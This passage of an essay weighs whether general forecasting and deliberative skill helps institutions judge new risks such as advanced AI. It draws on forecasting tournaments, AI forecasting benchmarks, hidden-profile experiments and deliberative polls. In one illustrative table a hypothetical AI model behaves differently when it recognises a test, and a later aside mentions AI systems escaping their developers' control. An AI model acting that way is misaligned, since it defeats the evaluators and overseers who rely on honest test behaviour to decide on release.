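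All of the countries faced the same virus, and adding more countries to the comparison would not solve that problem. A disease carried by mosquitoes, or one that mostly killed children, would have produced a different ranking. Several of the advantages that mattered most in 2020 were specific to a virus that travels with people. An island could keep COVID-19 out by closing its airports, but that would not protect it from an AI model copied over the internet.

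## Forecasting tournaments: whether skill carries over to new technology

Forecasting tournaments test whether skill carries over more cleanly than COVID-19 did, because they include hundreds of questions, while COVID-19 was a single event that researchers could compare across many countries. Tournaments help assess the sceptics' claims about knowledge and judgment, but they provide very little evidence about speed, since forecasters do not have to implement anything.

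### How forecasts are scored

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a ceasefire will last until June, and it does, her score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it collapses, her score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

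A single score mostly reflects luck. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to luck, which skill cannot reduce, and the second measures the forecaster's error. If the ceasefire had a 70 per cent chance of lasting, luck contributes 0.21 to her expected score and her error contributes 0.01. Researchers therefore need many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. The expected score is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

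### The Good Judgment Project

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) traces Tetlock's interest in forecasting to the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the cold war was going that it was unclear what made them experts.

From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, which easily beat its competitors. A typical question was whether a president would lose office, or a country would test a missile, before a given date. Most questions had an answer within a year.

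The project randomly assigned volunteers to train or not, and to work alone or in teams. By its own figures, about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. The training included starting from how often similar events had happened before. Teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project also put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters in teams together. These superforecasters became about 50 per cent more accurate the following year, though that gain reflects both the selection of good forecasters and the effect of working together. A company that grew out of the project now sells superforecasters' predictions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes discussion and regular updating as essential to their method.

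This is good evidence for the optimists. Few of the volunteers were specialists in most of the countries they were asked about, so their skill must have carried over from one part of world politics to another. Crowds of forecasters also do fairly well on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds expected, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

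Even so, for nearly all these questions, forecasters could look up how often similar things had happened, and they soon found out whether they were right. They can do neither for an unprecedented risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

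### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament designed for such risks. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields answered 172 questions. Some questions were about the next few years, while others were about how likely humanity was to become extinct or suffer a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

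The participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts again. The organisers paid people for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

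The two groups ended up far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, roughly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Their forecasts were closest, in percentage points, on nuclear war.

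Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

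Some participants had simpler explanations. They argued in written comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Replies could take more than a week, and one participant had forgotten his own reasoning by the time he got one. Another wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. One participant who followed AI closely saw little sign that either group knew much about it that he didn't. The tournament can't show how much a better format would have helped.

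The specialists were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry more about AI. Specialists who agreed to spend months debating existential risks may already have thought them more plausible than most of their colleagues did. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

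The form of the question can also greatly change people's estimates when probabilities are small. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 50,000, than when they answered in percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less affected, but nobody repeated the experiment on the tournament's participants.

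Suppose an official consults the best generalists and some serious specialists, pays them to be accurate and gives them four months to settle their differences. Going by this result, she would still receive two estimates that differ eightfold, with no agreed way to choose between them. We would expect this sort of difficulty if the sceptics are right about judgment. But the specialists could not settle the matter either, so it doesn't follow that she should have hired more of them.

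### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the systems did much better than either group had expected.

| AI outcome | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
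|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad had been a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent would have had a Brier score of about 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6 per cent about 0.84, where lower is better. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, but both did worse than a person who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent, who would have scored 0.25.

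This partly supports the sceptics' claim about knowledge, since people who knew the field were less surprised by it. However, the four outcomes are close to a single piece of evidence because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. Someone who happened to expect rapid progress would have seemed skilled on all four.

For climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, but superforecasters were closer than specialists. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. One possible explanation for both the AI and climate results is that specialists tend to expect fast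 change in the technology they study. That tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology, even if they knew no more than superforecasters about how fast either would develop.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. General skill therefore improved accuracy about as much as expertise did.

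Yet individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One was to assume no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An agency could apply both rules quickly without hiring superforecasters, but it could not use the trend rule for a danger with no history.

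### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

People's accuracy on the early questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various long-run risks, so the organisers could not use it, as they had hoped, to judge whose views about 2100 to trust.

These scores don't show whether a superforecaster who gives AI a 0.4 per cent chance of ending humanity is more likely to be right than a specialist who says 3 per cent. This applies both to the first 38 questions, which the superforecaster might cite, and to the four AI questions, which the specialist might cite.

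But a near-zero correlation does not show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Suppose skill carries over perfectly and the true risk lies in the middle of the range of estimates. Good forecasters will give answers near the truth, while some bad ones will guess far too high and others far too low. Accuracy will then have no correlation with how high someone's estimate is. A better test would be whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do, though even that could mislead if they all read the same things.

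Noise and selection also push correlations towards zero. If the real correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4, but half the variation in short-run scores came from luck, the measured correlation would be only about 0.28. It would be lower still in a tournament that recruited mostly good forecasters, just as height would predict little about success among professional basketball players.

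Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve will do little to show which group forecasts better. If the specialists are right that extinction has a 6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters say 1 per cent, there is still a 94 per cent chance that humanity survives and the superforecasters get the better score. In the other 6 per cent of cases, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Researchers would need roughly 360 independent questions of the same kind to show reliably that 6 per cent was the better estimate.

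Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence about forecasts made five to eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys about AI that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. They cover 339 experts of the sort policy-makers would be likely to consult, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Unlike the 2022 tournament, the panel gives participants frequent feedback on AI itself, so it can test whether they learn.

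The early results repeat the pattern of 2022. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a panel member, compared forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

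Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he underestimated it too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He attributes part of his error to misreading the trend. On a test like this, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it as equal to a rise from 10 to 12. So extending the trend is good advice only if the forecaster knows enough about the subject to identify the trend correctly.

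The panel also had to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Superforecasters normally start from past frequencies, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. Todd put the chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

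The researchers' guess should worry sceptics as much as optimists, because it appears to have been wrong by almost three decades even though the researchers had extensive specific knowledge of how the systems worked.

Superforecasters have at least changed their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two rounds in which the panel's members rated how important AI will be by 2040. On the ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

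Revising a view when the evidence changes is a general skill, and here it seems to have carried over to a new technology. But the forecasters revised their views only after the surprises had happened, so an agency that waited for them would have been preparing for outdated systems. In the same survey, superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.5 hours, with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed in May, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

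Survey results can also be misread. When an outcome is too vague to measure, the surveys sometimes ask panel members to predict what share of the panel will later judge that it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one such answer, 23 per cent for rapid AI progress, as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. The two figures can differ because a forecaster could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

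Experts on the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has estimated a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The panel disagrees widely even about ordinary tests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 per cent by 2030. The institute hopes to identify consistently accurate forecasters and ask them about other subjects. Their forecasts would be a much better guide for officials than the median, provided that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting harm.

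### Predicting tests and predicting consequences

There is some reason to doubt that forecasting skill carries over to new technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the forecasts of 421 people who took an online survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted the technology well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. On a test of machine-learning research, they predicted a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

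The forecasters' predictions of AI's effects on the world were worse. They expected three leading companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies earned $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a beginner useful help with such weapons.

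That last error matters most to a government because it concerns a danger rather than a test score. But it comes from a single yes-or-no question, and events given a 30 per cent chance should happen nearly a third of the time.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in the best-known predictions by people who work on AI risk. Their technical forecasts mostly held up, but their political and cultural ones mostly didn't. They could predict AI systems' abilities by taking steady trends seriously, but the effects of AI will increasingly depend on elections, laws and rivalry between countries, where that method works badly. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers did well on those subjects. A government might therefore do best to use specialists to predict what the systems will be able to do and generalists to predict how legislatures and rival states will react.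 Nobody has yet tested that division of labour in a tournament.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

Governments may soon be able to get general forecasting skill from software. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains, scores AI systems on questions that nobody can answer when the systems make their forecasts, so the answers cannot be in their training data. Some questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and others, about events in the news, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

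Superforecasters were clearly ahead at first. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the early Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and about 0.122 for the best models, even when they could see the crowd's forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that after a later update the best model scored 0.101, still modestly behind the superforecasters.

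The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

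Good Judgment disputes what the comparison means. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss and revise theirs. It also objects to the questions, one of which asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, a subject with little relevance to national security. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also warned that AI systems would benefit from the many data-heavy questions and from being allowed repeated attempts. The company has an obvious interest in defending human forecasters, but the institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

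Another objection is that the models may be copying market prices, which may not exist for a new danger. On market questions the systems can see the current price, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the median superforecaster and Cassi's system, reliably beat the market price after allowing for the number of comparisons.

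Other evidence also indicates that the gap has nearly closed. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score relative to the professionals as −20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero would be a tie. The summer difference is far too small to be meaningful, though people still took the four highest individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete with the best humans.

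All this concerns ordinary questions whose answers arrive fairly soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats the best humans on these, and that researchers next need to find out how its accuracy declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The institute already publishes a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. These estimates are inexpensive and frequent, but like the ones people made in 2022, they can't be scored against a record, because none of the catastrophes has happened.

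Progress in forecasting by AI both helps and hurts the optimists' argument. It makes one part of general competence available to any institution that wants it, including a small ministry that could never afford a team of superforecasters. But it also weakens the case for paying to train human forecasters. The ability to choose the right questions and act on the answers remains scarce.

### Whether anyone uses the forecasts

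More accurate forecasts help the long-term future only if they change decisions. Suppose a £100 million precaution would prevent a £2 billion loss. A ministry should pay for it if the chance of the loss is above 5 per cent. Improving the estimate from 63 to 65 per cent is worth nothing here, because the ministry should act either way. A forecast that correctly moves the estimate from 3 to 8 per cent is worth £60 million, since the precaution now prevents an expected loss of £160 million. If the ministry acts on only one such forecast in ten, the average value falls to £6 million, and it would gain more from acting on more forecasts than from any further improvement in their accuracy.

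On this view, some of the disagreement in the 2022 tournament matters less than it appears to. Either a 1 per cent or a 6 per cent chance of human extinction would justify governments spending much more on prevention than they do now, at least if the spending works.

In 2026 effective altruists argued over whether forecasting had justified its funding. A critic who had been the top-ranked forecaster on one platform estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it, and he urged funders to stop. He thought forecasting was a method without a clear problem to solve. He said that after spending that much, supporters should be able to name decisions that forecasting had clearly improved, much as animal welfare groups can count hens that no longer live in cages. In his view, funders had mostly paid for platforms and software, whereas people who needed forecasts would have paid for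 answers to particular questions. He also warned that forecasting feels productive because it is fun, so someone can spend an evening moving a market from 57 to 53 per cent and believe he has improved the world's understanding.

A researcher who leads a forecasting organisation replied that much of the benefit is confidential. By his account, forecasting research has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has reached senior national security officials in the United States. He could give few details, but offered one public example. He said the 2022 tournament helped persuade a large funder to pay for better tests of AI. Participants had predicted that AI would soon outgrow most existing tests, and their forecasts for those tests did little to explain why they disagreed about the danger. He thought it fair to compare the field with research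 groups that publish statistics for everyone, whose effects are also diffuse and hard to trace. But he conceded that superforecasters' and experts' accuracy on AI had disappointed him, and that the field had far less influence than he had hoped.

Others noticed that almost all his examples were about AI. One reader thought that little of the defence would remain without them, and that funders should therefore compare this work with other spending on AI safety rather than treat it as a general improvement in how institutions think. He largely agreed, since most of his organisation's money had gone to forecasting AI or automating forecasting.

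Forecasting is one of the purest examples of general competence, because its methods should apply to any subject. When its defenders in this exchange had to show that it had helped powerful institutions, they cited cases where people had applied it to one danger, recruited specialists in that danger and written questions for particular decision-makers. The general method may have been necessary, but the work that reached decision-makers was largely targeted.

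The evidence is thin on both sides. Outsiders cannot check confidential successes, and people who work in forecasting have reason to overestimate its influence. That influence can also be harmful. One critic of the 2022 tournament feared that its low estimates of AI risk might have made companies' safety policies worse. But the lack of famous successes after only a few years is weak evidence of failure, especially since some forecasts are meant to help prevent events, and prevented events go unnoticed.

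A grantmaker with forecasting experience offered a more modest defence. He doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63 per cent than to one of 65 per cent, and thought further gains in precision were probably not worth pursuing. He valued the process of making a forecast, because it makes officials write down a clear question, discover where they disagree and notice when they were wrong. If he is right, a ministry that gets its probabilities from an AI system could lose much of the benefit.

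Novelty also hinders forecasting most at the stage of writing the questions. Tournament organisers give participants a list of possible events, so they have already done some of the work of identifying what might happen. A British health official in 2019 with access to the world's best forecasters would have learned the chance of a coronavirus pandemic only if she had thought to ask about one.

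## Experiments on groups and public deliberation

In most institutions, a group such as a cabinet committee or a panel of advisers has to decide what a forecast means and what to do about it. Psychologists can give groups a problem with a known answer in a laboratory and see whether they find it. Their experiments bear on the sceptics' claims about knowledge and judgment. Experience with public deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies, also bears on the claim about speed.

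### Whether some groups are good at everything

If small groups have something like general competence, those that do well on one task should tend to do well on others. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text, and then played draughts against a computer.

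Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers used factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in scores a single underlying ability could account for. The main factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the next largest for 18 per cent. In a second study, of 152 groups, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. In intelligence tests on individuals, the main factor usually accounts for between 30 and 50 per cent.

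The 43 per cent overstates how much the tasks had in common. Even if five tasks had nothing in common, the main factor would account for about 20 per cent of the total variation, because each task would contribute a fifth. An average correlation of 0.28 raises this to roughly (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42 per cent. When Woolley and colleagues counted only what the tasks had in common, they got 31 per cent in the first study and 35 per cent in the second, so most of the variation between groups depended on the task.

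A group's general score had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played draughts, while the average intelligence of its members barely helped to predict the result. Groups with higher scores shared speaking time more evenly, and their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The researchers only observed who spoke, so they can't say whether taking turns made the groups better, or whether a ministry could improve its committees at little expense by having members share speaking time.

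Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had barely tried. A few groups that give up and do badly at everything can make unrelated tasks look related. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks that a team's success depends on several separate things, such as leadership and communication, and that managers like the idea of a general factor because they want a "silver bullet".

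In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the explanation about effort. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

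The pooled analysis would be more convincing if Woolley had not been on the team. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by her and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. They put the correlation between a group's general score and its performance on other tasks at 0.26, so the general score would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in that performance. *High-performing teams*, a more recent study of 85 university students, found two factors instead of one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reexamined the 22 studies and now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

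Some groups are probably better than others at many things, but the advantage may be small, and it may be smallest on the kinds of task that unprecedented risks present. In a comparison of 21 experiments, groups showed a general ability on well-structured tasks, which have clear goals and rules, but not on ill-structured ones. Deciding whether a new AI system is dangerous is ill-structured, unlike draughts, because part of the task is settling what "dangerous" should mean. The laboratory groups also never had to rely on one member for specialist knowledge that the rest could not check.

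### Hidden profiles

Committees that deal with technology depend on knowledge that is divided among their members. Psychologists study how groups use such knowledge with hidden-profile experiments, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best answer, but each member's share points to a worse one.

Suppose three officials have to decide whether a company may release an AI model. They know five facts between them, all equally important.

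| Fact about the model | Engineer | Tester | Biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| For release: it passed the standard tests | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| For release: its developer has a good record | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Against: thieves could easily copy it | Knows | | |
| Against: it behaves differently when it recognises a test | | Knows | |
| Against: it gives useful advice on growing viruses | | | Knows |

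The three officials all know the same two reasons to allow the release, and each knows a different reason to forbid it, so all three arrive in favour. Together they know three reasons against and two in favour, but they will discover this only if each mentions the reason the others don't know.

If three people each know a different reason against a proposal, they probably won't mention all three when they meet. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact that he or she knows. A fact that all three know will come up in 78 per cent of meetings (1 − 0.6³), but a fact that only one person knows will come up in 40 per cent. All three reasons against the proposal will come up in 6 per cent of meetings (0.4³). Even if a good chair doubled everyone's chance to 80 per cent, all three would come up only about half the time.

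Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. The researchers warned all the students that other members might know things they didn't.

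Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose candidate A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with partial information. Discussion did not help, and in one version the share of students who preferred A fell from 25 per cent before it to 20 per cent afterwards. The seven partially informed groups that chose him all happened to start with at least two members who already preferred him.

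Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a pooled analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the facts. Paying participants to choose the best candidate doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes did this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

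### What a facilitator can fix

These meetings may have been badly run, and running meetings well is part of general competence. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether help with the discussion improved decisions in 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes of online chat to choose a city to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 when all the facts were counted and its nearest rival scored 2, but every member's own information favoured the rival. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had an AI facilitator.

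With the AI facilitator, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of groups, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. But 23 per cent of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the unaided groups, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 21 per cent of those that saw the message. The differences in how often groups chose the best city are small enough to be due to chance.

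The groups had trouble both sharing facts and weighing them. If the unaided groups had added up the good and bad facts raised in their discussions, 60 per cent would have chosen the best city, about twice as many as did. Participants in every condition thought they had done well, so a committee's satisfaction with its discussion is poor evidence that it reached the right answer.

Repetition may be part of the reason. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen alone, without any discussion, to recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Without repetition, people rated the better applicant at about 60 out of 100 and the weaker one at 46. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the better one's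 bad points, people rated the two about equally. Listeners told to ignore the repetition rated the weaker applicant higher, at 60 compared with 55 for the better one.

### Technical knowledge held by a few

These results support the sceptics' claim about judgment. An agency can employ the right specialists, include them in its meetings and still make decisions without using what they know. Hiring more specialists won't help if the committee keeps discussing what everyone already knows, such as the developer's good reputation.

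But the experiments also exaggerate the problem. Their designers arrange the facts so that every member starts out wrong, which seldom happens with real evidence. A biologist who knew that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus would hardly treat that as one point among five. The greater danger is that each specialist knows something that seems minor on its own, such as an odd test result. Real committees also have weeks instead of ten minutes, and can ask for written evidence. People whom the group already respects bring up unshared facts more readily, so it may help to give the specialist a formal role.

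The bias can also make discussion exaggerate a danger, for example when everyone on a committee has read the same alarming headline and only the tester knows why the result was an error.

Governments should be careful about using groups of AI models to avoid these problems. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden-profile test to such groups and finds similar failures. Its benchmark includes only tasks that models usually get right with all the facts and seldom get right when each has only its own share, so any failure has to come from how they combine information.

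### How assemblies and deliberative polls work

Reformers who want better deliberation often favour a body larger than a committee, such as a citizens' assembly. Organisers invite people at random, and from those who accept they choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members usually meet over several weekends to read briefings, question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator, and then vote on recommendations.

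A deliberative poll works similarly but measures participants' opinions instead of producing recommendations. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*. Participants first rate a list of proposals from 0 to 10. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and question a panel of experts. At the end they rate the same proposals again.

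A good poll also surveys a control group that doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50 to 60 per cent among participants, but a scandal in the news raises it from 50 to 56 per cent in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for about 4 of the 10 points.

Random selection is important because people who volunteer to discuss AI are likely to have unusually strong views about it. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* describes a small group of volunteers who had been discussing the existential risks of AI and realised that they could not find out what the public wanted by talking to one another.

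### What people concluded about AI

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. According to the lab's page on the event, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not systems that generate text or images. The poll therefore concerned a kind of harm that regulators already know something about.

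The samples are small. When people are evenly divided on a question, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a random sample of 202 and about 14 for a random sample of 52. Researchers can detect smaller changes of mind by comparing each person's answers before and after, but they could easily miss a real difference between Colorado and the rest of the country.

Two other projects indicate which way opinions changed. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and others on the use of AI in decision-making. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about specific uses. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a deliberative poll about chatbots that the lab ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Deliberation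 and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, uses that poll to study how changes of opinion differ between social groups. It notes that earlier research had found that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

The participants had learned about uses of AI, so their reduced worry may not show that people worry less when they understand more. People who spent a weekend studying how AI systems had escaped their developers' control might have become more worried. A useful experiment would randomly assign groups to different but equally accurate briefings and measure how much their views differed afterward. If the difference were large, whoever wrote the briefing would have influenced the final vote as much as the discussion did.

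### GM Nation and the Danish consensus conferences

In 2003, the British government consulted the public about an unfamiliar technology, genetically modified (GM) crops, in a debate called GM Nation. Over about six weeks in June and July, people held more than 600 meetings around the country and returned some 37,000 questionnaires. Just over half of the respondents opposed growing GM crops in Britain under any circumstances.

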